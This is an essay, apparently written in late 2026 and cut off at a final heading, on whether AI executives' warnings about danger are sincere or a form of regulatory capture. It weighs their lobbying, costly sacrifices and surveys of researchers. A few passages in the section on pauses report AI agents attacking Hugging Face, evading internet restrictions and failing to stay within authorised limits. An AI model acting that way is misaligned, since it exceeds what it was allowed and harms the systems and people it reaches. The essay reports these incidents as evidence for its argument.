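The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that regulation of new technologies is prone to capture, and that there are good reasons to expect it in AI safety. The R Street Institute argues that public fear makes legislators keen to act, and that they know so little about the technology that they depend on the companies to explain it. Companies can then suggest definitions that shift the costs onto others. The institute adds that big companies have already paid for their lobbyists, while the founders of future start-ups have no one to represent them.

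These conditions make capture easier, but they don't determine whether it makes rules stricter or weaker. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to get a burdensome rule for its competitors or a weak one for itself.

R Street thinks competition gives incumbents the motive. It says the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and the lead has passed among five or six companies with another ten close behind. Incumbents in that position would certainly like protection. But the same competition makes protection hard to get from a rule that all the leading companies must obey. Salop and Scheffman's strategy works when the market price rises, and Anthropic can't raise its price far if Google has the same costs and is competing for the same customers.

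Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against laws aimed at a particular technology. He says the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few companies, which organise to get it, while the costs are spread across a public that hardly notices. He would rather rely on general law, such as the right to sue for damages. That would leave companies with fewer special rules to shape, but it would also mean waiting for somebody to be harmed, which is a poor way to deal with the catastrophes that safety advocates have in mind. Amodei wants both regulation and lawsuits.

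Defenders of AI rules often reply that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind, and a good deal of evidence supports them. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carried stricter duties. The technology companies' trade group CCIA has campaigned for a single national standard and this year asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he later signed, according to Broadband Breakfast.

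There are exceptions, though. In 2018 Amazon raised its minimum pay to $15 an hour and said it would lobby for a higher federal minimum wage, which would raise costs for shops that still paid less. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested that online platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems. Critics said smaller platforms couldn't afford them, although Zuckerberg had suggested making the standard proportionate to a platform's size.

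The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the current debate looks like capture. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he thinks real capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. This is a fair point about the essays and the leaked bill, which critics were able to criticize in detail within days, but it is less reassuring about what would happen after a law passed. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework would have an agency review every year which companies are covered, and far fewer people will be watching in the fifth year than in the first.

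## Comparing the accusation with what people did

An executive who really fears AI would publish essays about the danger, and so would one who only wanted the publicity. The essays therefore tell us little about their author's motives. Conduct is better evidence, but only where a sincere person and a profit-seeker would act differently. The rule for revising one's opinion is:

odds of sincerity after an act = odds before × (chance that a sincere person would do it ÷ chance that a profit-seeker would)

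To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we start out 50% confident that an executive is sincere. If 90% of sincere executives and 80% of profit-seeking ones would publish a warning, publishing one raises our estimate only to 53%. If 30% of sincere executives and 3% of profit-seeking ones would sell shares that gave them a conflict of interest, selling raises it to 91%. Keeping the shares lowers it only from 50% to 42%, because most sincere executives would keep them too. A single sacrifice can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity, but not making it is weaker evidence of profit-seeking than critics tend to assume.

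A sale like that is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would find it too expensive. To count as one, an act has to cost more than it brings in. If a delay costs a company $1 billion but brings in $2 billion from customers who trust it more, a profit-seeker would delay too. If it brings in only $400 million, a profit-seeker wouldn't delay, and a sincere executive would do so only if the extra safety seemed worth at least the remaining $600 million.

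Much of what AI companies offer as proof of good faith is weak evidence by this standard, because safety teams, published research and voluntary policies all help a company to hire. Amodei says he asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest in it. That may be a good way to spread the practice, but a company that only wanted the recruits would adopt it too. It is more useful to ask when someone first held a view, whether they support rules that would bind them, and what they have given up.

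### Warnings from before the companies existed

In October 2026, Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped the AI Futures Project with one of its forecasts, so he isn't neutral either. He relied heavily on timing, arguing that the companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. He also argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the alleged plots would be very stupid.

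His first example of an early warning is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he took part in a long discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that already studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. MIRI (2014) published a summary and an edited transcript. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for the institute. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he, Amodei and the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt had doubts about MIRI's strategy. OpenAI was founded two years after the meeting, and Anthropic seven years after it.

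Amodei mostly argued the less alarming side in those 62 pages. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure "implausible". In the transcript from MIRI, Amodei called Yudkowsky's example a strangely written AI, and suggested that many systems capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that crippled them. He doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see how its perception worked. But he worried about a system that planned around people's reactions to what it told them, and proposed limiting how much feedback it could get before its designers changed it.

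Alexander is right that Amodei took the subject seriously before he could make money from it, but "the exact same warnings" is an exaggeration. Amodei says only that he was working on the risks by 2016.

The evidence from 2017 is better. That July, a blogger investigating the risk from superintelligence sought out Amodei for *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) because Amodei was a machine-learning researcher who worried about AI. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours the same month, which Alexander quotes, Amodei said he feared an "arms race" in which safety would suffer, and hoped AI organisations would cooperate instead. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander cites, Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley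 recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

Hedley's coalition closely resembles what Amodei proposed in September 2026, when he had billions of dollars in shares. Karpf objects that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while his company leads the race and talks of a $30 trillion market. But Amodei also wanted coordination in 2017, when his employer, OpenAI, was behind Google's DeepMind and was a nonprofit with no shares to give him. A company that is behind can also profit from a slowdown, though that is a different accusation from Karpf's.

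Other leaders also spoke early. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. But someone who warned early may still stand to gain later, as Musk's case shows. In March 2023 he registered his own AI company, and later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. The pause would have applied only to systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk's company had no system yet, so signing did it no harm, and a pause might have helped it catch up.

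### How shares could bend an early belief

Someone can form an honest opinion and then unknowingly adjust it to suit a stake they acquire later. In 1995 the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident and asked them to settle the claim. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

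This partly supports Alexander, because it suggests that people judge a question more fairly before they have a side. Amodei read the early evidence about powerful AI before he had one. But most of the evidence has appeared since he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so he has interpreted most of it while having a side.

If owning shares has biased Amodei's opinion, we should look for the effect in his belief that the right people can build AI safely enough. His business depends on this more than on the belief that AI is dangerous, which plenty of people hold without owning an AI company. As thezvi points out, Amodei "has to take this position" on safety, because it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. He feared an arms race in 2017 and then founded one of the main competitors, so he needs a reason why his taking part makes things better.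 His reason may be a good one, since adding a careful company could help if several others will build the technology anyway. But Alexander's evidence about the early warnings doesn't bear on this reason, and outsiders should examine the reason more carefully than the warnings.

Between 2023 and 2025, Sam Altman apparently changed his mind about what governments should do, though he never withdrew his warning about AI. When he asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he said he owned no shares in OpenAI. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". Any influence his job had on him didn't depend on owning shares.

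### Who backed which law

Lobbying is a better test than belief because a company can estimate what a bill would cost it. Depending on the motive, a profit-seeker would push for strict rules or drop their support for a bill once it included penalties. A sincere advocate may object to a bad bill but should support a good one, even if it restricts them.

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is the clearest example. It would have made the largest developers write and follow safety plans, and made them liable for catastrophes caused by carelessness. The original version would also have created a state agency and let the attorney general sue a careless company before anyone was harmed.

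In a letter in July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it to drop the new agency and to penalise companies for catastrophes that had happened or were imminent, instead of for inadequate precautions. Legislators accepted much of this in August. In a second letter from Anthropic, on 21 August, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain.

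On the same day, OpenAI came out against the bill. Jason Kwon argued on the company's behalf that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it, some of them against their employer's position.

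Anthropic's letters don't fit the charge that it wants to burden competitors, because it asked for a weaker bill that would cost everyone less. They better fit the charge that it wants to ward off regulation, because the version it asked for removed the state's power to act before a disaster. But a company that only wanted to stop the bill could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing it. Instead, while the industry was pressing the governor hard to veto the bill, Amodei told him it was probably worth having.

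Amodei had justified the amendments by saying the science was too young for detailed rules. If that was his real reason, Anthropic should have accepted stricter enforcement as testing improved. In November 2026 he did propose letting the government block models before they did harm. But the draft bill Anthropic was circulating weeks earlier still limited that power to the most extreme dangers. Either the backlash to the draft changed Anthropic's mind, or Amodei offers the government more power in his essays than his lobbyists do in bills.

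After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, a transparency bill. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had already agreed to federal or European safety arrangements. Anthropic risked little by supporting SB 53, because it was already publishing much of what the law required and the largest fine was $1 million per violation. Its endorsement is consistent with sincerity, but also with wanting to make competitors adopt its own practices.

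Amodei took a greater risk in June 2025, when he opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws in The New York Times. The ban would have saved Anthropic money, and the Trump administration's allies wanted it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. His opposition is hard to reconcile with the parts of the 2026 draft bill that would have overridden state laws.

OpenAI's conduct over the European Union's AI Act is the hardest to reconcile with the accusation. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system and that any strict duties should depend on how somebody used the model. Parliament's version of the law largely took this approach. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, then told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat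 within days. Time magazine revealed the paper's existence that June.

Altman wanted licences for future systems far more powerful than GPT-3, and OpenAI wanted lighter rules for the products it was already selling. A person who feared only future systems might honestly hold both positions. They were also very convenient for OpenAI, because the strict rules would not have covered any product it already had.

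European companies lobbied as well. The French developer Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a government minister, fought for lighter treatment of models like its own. The Act still put duties on developers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 the EU published a voluntary code for meeting them.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave qualified support | Endorsed before it passed |
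| OpenAI | Lobbied against "high-risk" status for its models; signed the code | Opposed | Asked to substitute federal or EU commitments |
| Google | Signed the code, with reservations | Opposed | No endorsement before it passed |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | No endorsement before it passed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Musk supported it | No endorsement before it passed |

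### Lobbying in private

Most lobbying happens in meetings, so public letters may give a misleading picture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with people who had observed lobbying closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with people who worked or had worked in Congress. The rest were with researchers, advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, including four in Europe. The interviewers asked what AI companies wanted from policy, then showed a list of ways to influence it and asked which ones mattered. Two researchers coded the answers independently.

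Most of the interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI companies weren't trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't yet made their products commercially successful. The other thought the idea made no sense for an industry in which training a model could cost $1 billion. The first reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's sales since then, but the second still applies to competition among the leading companies.

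People in 15 of the interviews described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. People in 13 described direct advocacy, and people in nine described companies controlling information, for example by withholding details of how they trained a model. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private. One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend more. That would explain Anthropic's support for SB 53 quite well. Another interviewee thought some companies really did put public safety first.

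The study is limited as evidence about motives because the interviewers contacted nobody who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so no company could explain itself. Its numbers measure how many people mentioned a method, not how well it worked. Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of some accusers, such as Andreessen, because companies that complain of capture often stand to gain from the complaint.

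In a newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial written comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, checked its work against 101 documents they had marked up by hand, and sorted the sources by type. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. One theory of capture predicts the opposite, that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can check.

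That result is mildly reassuring about one method of influence. But a company that can meet with officials may not bother with citations. The study also measured only what commenters cited, so it doesn't show whether businesses asked for stricter or looser rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues were more critical in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched news coverage of major AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. This is good evidence that AI companies use the usual methods of corporate influence, but it is less useful for judging sincerity, because a company that sincerely wanted a safety law would also hire lobbyists and talk to journalists.

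### What slowing down has cost

Several examples support Amodei's claim that Anthropic gives up revenue for its mission, and the strongest may be its decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022. Anthropic had a working version that summer and didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic got little publicity for waiting, so the decision is hard to explain as advertising. But nobody knew in 2022 how many people would want a chatbot. The sacrifice should be measured by what Anthropic expected to lose at the time, which was probably much less than what it did lose.

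Altman accused Anthropic of marketing its Mythos model through fear. In an October post quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had its headlines by April, so if it had wanted only publicity, it could have started selling the model widely in May. A shortage of computing power could also explain the wait, since very large models need a lot of it to run.

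Some sacrifices also hurt competitors. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control. By its own estimate, this cost it the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It gave security reasons, but the decision also kept its best models away from the companies most likely to copy them.

The six-week delay is harder to judge. Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no security incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

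We can roughly estimate the cost of the delay. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October. If the new model would have raised them by 10% and it arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses a little over $900 million. That is a lot of money, but only about 1.2% of a year's sales. If a reputation for caution increased sales by that much, or persuaded Congress to leave Anthropic alone, the delay would pay for itself. The delay therefore costs too much to be an empty gesture, but Anthropic could still have a profit motive for it.

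We can't tell from the share price which it was. The shares closed up 15.9% after the announcement, but techtrenches.dev points out that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy them that day. It adds that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft. Investors could hardly have been reacting to the delay if they had known about it for a month.

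This early disclosure counts against the charge that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity on 30 November. The company presumably did postpone something, since a false prospectus carries legal risk. But the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and its products kept appearing on time, including two new models ten days before the listing.

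The delay also looks smaller given Anthropic's overall speed. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all that work had stopped for six weeks, which it didn't, Anthropic would have made about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it would have at its earlier speed.

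Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is an even smaller sacrifice. Lotz describes it as an experiment and a small first step. The law Amodei wants would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has volunteered for less than a quarter of the proposed minimum. Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security research, and the company decides what counts as such. An executive who feared losing ground to a less careful competitor would choose a short wait, but so would one who wanted credit for waiting while giving up almost nothing.

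OpenAI has stopped work more often than Anthropic, usually after something went wrong. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and said it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Later in September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused further training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

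Shelving a finished product is expensive, and an unscrupulous company might have released it, but OpenAI's decision doesn't necessarily show concern for humanity. A company that cared only about money would also hesitate to sell software that might break into somebody's computers. The customer could sue, and OpenAI already faced questions from Congress. The decision does count against the idea that danger helps sell products, because OpenAI evidently thought this danger would cost more than it earned.

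### A dropped promise and two busy weeks in September

From 2023, Anthropic had a written policy of pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. This was its best evidence of sincerity about safety, since the promise would have bound it when it most wanted to continue. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies.

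The argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without that condition. The price of keeping the promise had since changed. A profit-seeker would almost certainly have dropped it before it became expensive. A sincere executive might also have dropped it after concluding that it no longer helped, but some would have kept it. By the formula above, changing the promise counts against Anthropic and makes its current promises less informative.

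Promises that depend on competitors are especially easy to make. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) noted how convenient this would be for a company with billions of dollars coming in. The November delay answers part of this objection, because Anthropic delayed without asking anyone to join it.

Neither company's releases in September 2026 suggested much restraint. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as its first model with critical cyber abilities. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which led a widely used ranking of AI models by the end of the month.

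Whether releasing Opus 5.5 was hypocritical depends on what Amodei claims to believe. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Someone who believed that and then released Opus 5.5 would be hard to defend. Amodei thinks the risks can become "very small" with good choices and opposes a full stop, so releasing a model he considers safe is consistent with his stated views. Lifland may well have the better argument about the danger, but Amodei could be wrong about it and still be sincere.

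### How the charges fare

This record can test the charges against companies. It offers little evidence about people who live on donations or might sell audits, since few of them have a model they could delay.

| Charge | Conduct that fits it | Conduct that doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules shut out competitors | Anthropic endorsed a law requiring what it already did | Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Mostly fails |
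| Danger advertises the product | Anthropic publicised a delay that investors already knew about | It held back the first Claude quietly; OpenAI shelved a model that it might have sold | Fits both explanations |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | OpenAI asked for rules on future systems while resisting European rules on current ones | Amodei and Altman worried about future systems before they had products to protect | Plausible for OpenAI in 2023, weak elsewhere |
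| Safety work wards off binding law | OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047; Anthropic weakened its enforcement and later dropped its own pause promise | Anthropic supported the amended bill and opposed a ban on state laws | Strongest charge, though weaker against Anthropic |

The most common accusation, that large AI developers want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors, fits their actions worst. When legislators proposed a demanding law, no large developer tried to make it harsher for small competitors, and most tried to stop it. The accusation that they want to avoid regulation fits much more of what they did. It can be true even if nobody is lying about the danger, since a person can fear AI and still prefer to be the one who decides what to do about it.

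Amodei's November proposals do make it easier to expose him if Anthropic's actions contradict his words. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) acknowledged that they had more detail and more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. If Anthropic's lobbyists now resist a bill containing those limits, critics can quote him. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a complete ban on superintelligence, replied to the essay that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, which is a fair criticism until a bill reaches a vote.

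The same test applies to the accusers, and most of them have given up even less. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Nvidia oppose rules that would cost them money, and none of them has an obvious record of supporting one that did. They may be sincere, since someone who thought the rules were harmful would oppose them too, but their conduct is no better evidence of sincerity than an essay by Amodei.

January will be a better test of Anthropic's delay. If training starts on time, we will learn little, because the safety work may really be finished. If OpenAI or Google has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, the extension will cost far more than the first six weeks did. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could say whether the security work was complete on the day training began.

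## Consulting people who have no stake in the outcome

If worry about AI came mainly from financial interest, it would be weaker among people without that interest, and weakest among people who would lose money if the worry spread. An accuser can check this by asking university researchers, people who have left AI companies, and people whose careers depend on fast progress. Their answers can show whether people without shares in Anthropic reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, though not whether Amodei means what he says.

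### The AI Impacts survey

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, though the answers date from late 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

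The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of the question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Asked about safety research, 72% wanted more or much more of it. They were split on speed, with 34% preferring faster development over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. Many researchers therefore take the danger seriously without wanting the slowdown Amodei wants.

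Alexander says that most of the respondents are academics with no company affiliation. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, who publish less than they used to. The respondents do have a stake in AI, but it mostly gives them a reason to play down the risks, because a frightened public might restrict their field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. The answer on safety research is the most open to suspicion, since researchers want research funding, but most of the respondents don't work on safety, so the money would go to others.

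There is less evidence for Alexander's claim that outsiders are as worried as people inside the companies. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in its 2023 survey and reported a median of at least 5% for both groups. So the worry isn't confined to industry, but one group could still be much more worried than the other.

Academics and company researchers seem to differ in how much growth they expect from AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Perhaps company researchers believe in explosive growth because it would make their shares valuable. But they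 have also seen unreleased models, and people who already expect explosive growth are more likely to join a frontier developer. Twenty-five interviews can't show which of these explanations is right.

The researchers' priorities also differ from those in the chief executives' essays. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. But they give some support to critics who say extinction gets too large a share of attention.

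### What could distort the answers

About nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. If worried researchers were likelier to reply, the survey overstates the worry. Suppose they were twice as likely. Then the share of all researchers who would give at least a 10% chance is:

(51 ÷ 2) ÷ (51 ÷ 2 + 49) = 34%

If people who hold the opinion were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, 26% of the people invited would hold it. That would be a serious bias, but 26% is still about 5,000 people.

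Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the real bias is much smaller. Her figures are from the 2023 survey, which 15% of those invited answered. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid people to take part so that those with little interest in the subject would answer too, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about these effects gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

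Grace is defending her own survey, but the last result would be hard to explain if activists had filled in the forms. That result also has a drawback, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about a question is poorly informed as well as unbiased, and their answer of "5%" may just mean "I have no idea". Anyone who looks for people without a stake will keep meeting this problem, because people who study a danger closely usually acquire a stake in it.

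We can also compare the researchers with groups we know are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the event. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk community answered a similar question about the period before 2100.

| Group | Median | Mean |
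|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety and existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | about 50% | 50.5% |

The researchers are very different from the Harvard audience, which is mildly reassuring about who answered the survey. The safety leaders' median estimate is two and a half times the researchers'. Worried people choose safety jobs, so we would expect a gap even if the salaries had no effect, and an accuser can't use the gap alone to show that those jobs raised the leaders' estimates.

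The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023 the median estimate was 5% when AI Impacts asked about AI causing human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when it asked about humans losing control of AI and suffering the same fate. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. In their peer-reviewed paper on the earlier rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. Forecasts of automation varied much more. In 2024 the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't expect the chance that every occupation would be automated to reach 50% until 2098.

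Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 survey and to the attention effective altruists give to speculative dangers. Grace replied that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes that the field can't agree on anything, because a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of disaster at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He is right that nobody should quote 10% as a scientific finding, and Grace herself calls the answers rough guesses. But the spread matters less for judging motives. If companies had invented the fear to sell software or shut out competitors, it would be odd for half of a largely academic group to put the chance at 10% or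 more.

A newer poll is too small to add much. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Nearly 40% wanted slower development, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The poll took place a month after a researcher's resignation had made the subject front-page news.

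### People who left, and what it cost them

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known witness. Alexander says that Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but that has been true only since May 2023, when he left Google. He had worked there since it bought his start-up for $44 million ten years earlier. He was 75 when he left and already rich, so he gave up much less than a young researcher would have. He also kept some investments, and told a conference that month that he would hold on to his stake in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models. Hinton therefore has a stake in the outcome, but it gives him a reason to play the danger down. He still puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%.

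Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has spent his career at the University of Montreal. He co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020 for a reported $230 million. His share of that doesn't seem to be public. When he began warning about catastrophe in 2023, he had no evident way of profiting from these warnings, and he was casting doubt on the work that had made him famous. But in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, with about $30 million from donors who include long-standing funders of AI safety. He now runs an organisation that might struggle if people stopped worrying about AI, so his statements from 2023 are better evidence than his recent ones.

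When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused. Alexander puts his shares at $2 million, while The New York Times reported about $1.7 million at the time and said they made up most of what he owned. After the press exposed the policy, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's shares away. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose the money, and people who say he "gave up" $2 million are wrong. The risk he took is still evidence of his sincerity, because he couldn't have known that OpenAI would back down.

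It isn't clear whether he still owns the shares. If he does, he is campaigning against his own investment, which has probably risen a great deal, since OpenAI's valuation went from $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years of research on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander says he "likely" gave up millions of dollars, which is a sensible inference given what Anthropic's shares fetched two months later. Employees' shares vest over several years, and NDTV reported in September that Coxon left before his had vested. Neither he nor Anthropic appears to have published an amount, and he may still own OpenAI shares from his earlier job.

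Coxon gained attention in exchange. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for one post in the thread announcing his departure. In the thread, he denied that the talk of danger was "a marketing stunt". He wrote that senior people at the companies soften their language in public and express more fear in private. His account bears directly on the charge of exaggeration, but readers have only his word for it.

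According to Zee News, he then said on American television that a kill switch would probably work on many AI systems for now, that the people running the companies were "completely genuine", and that they should be allowed to regulate themselves. A critic who thinks Anthropic arranged his resignation will notice that these views are friendly to the company, but someone hired to frighten Congress into passing a law would be unlikely to recommend self-regulation.

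Some worried researchers still work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and said that the companies could stop without waiting for each other. The companies would have little reason to plant that last opinion. Palisade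 found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the interviews don't show how common their views are.

### Stakes other than money

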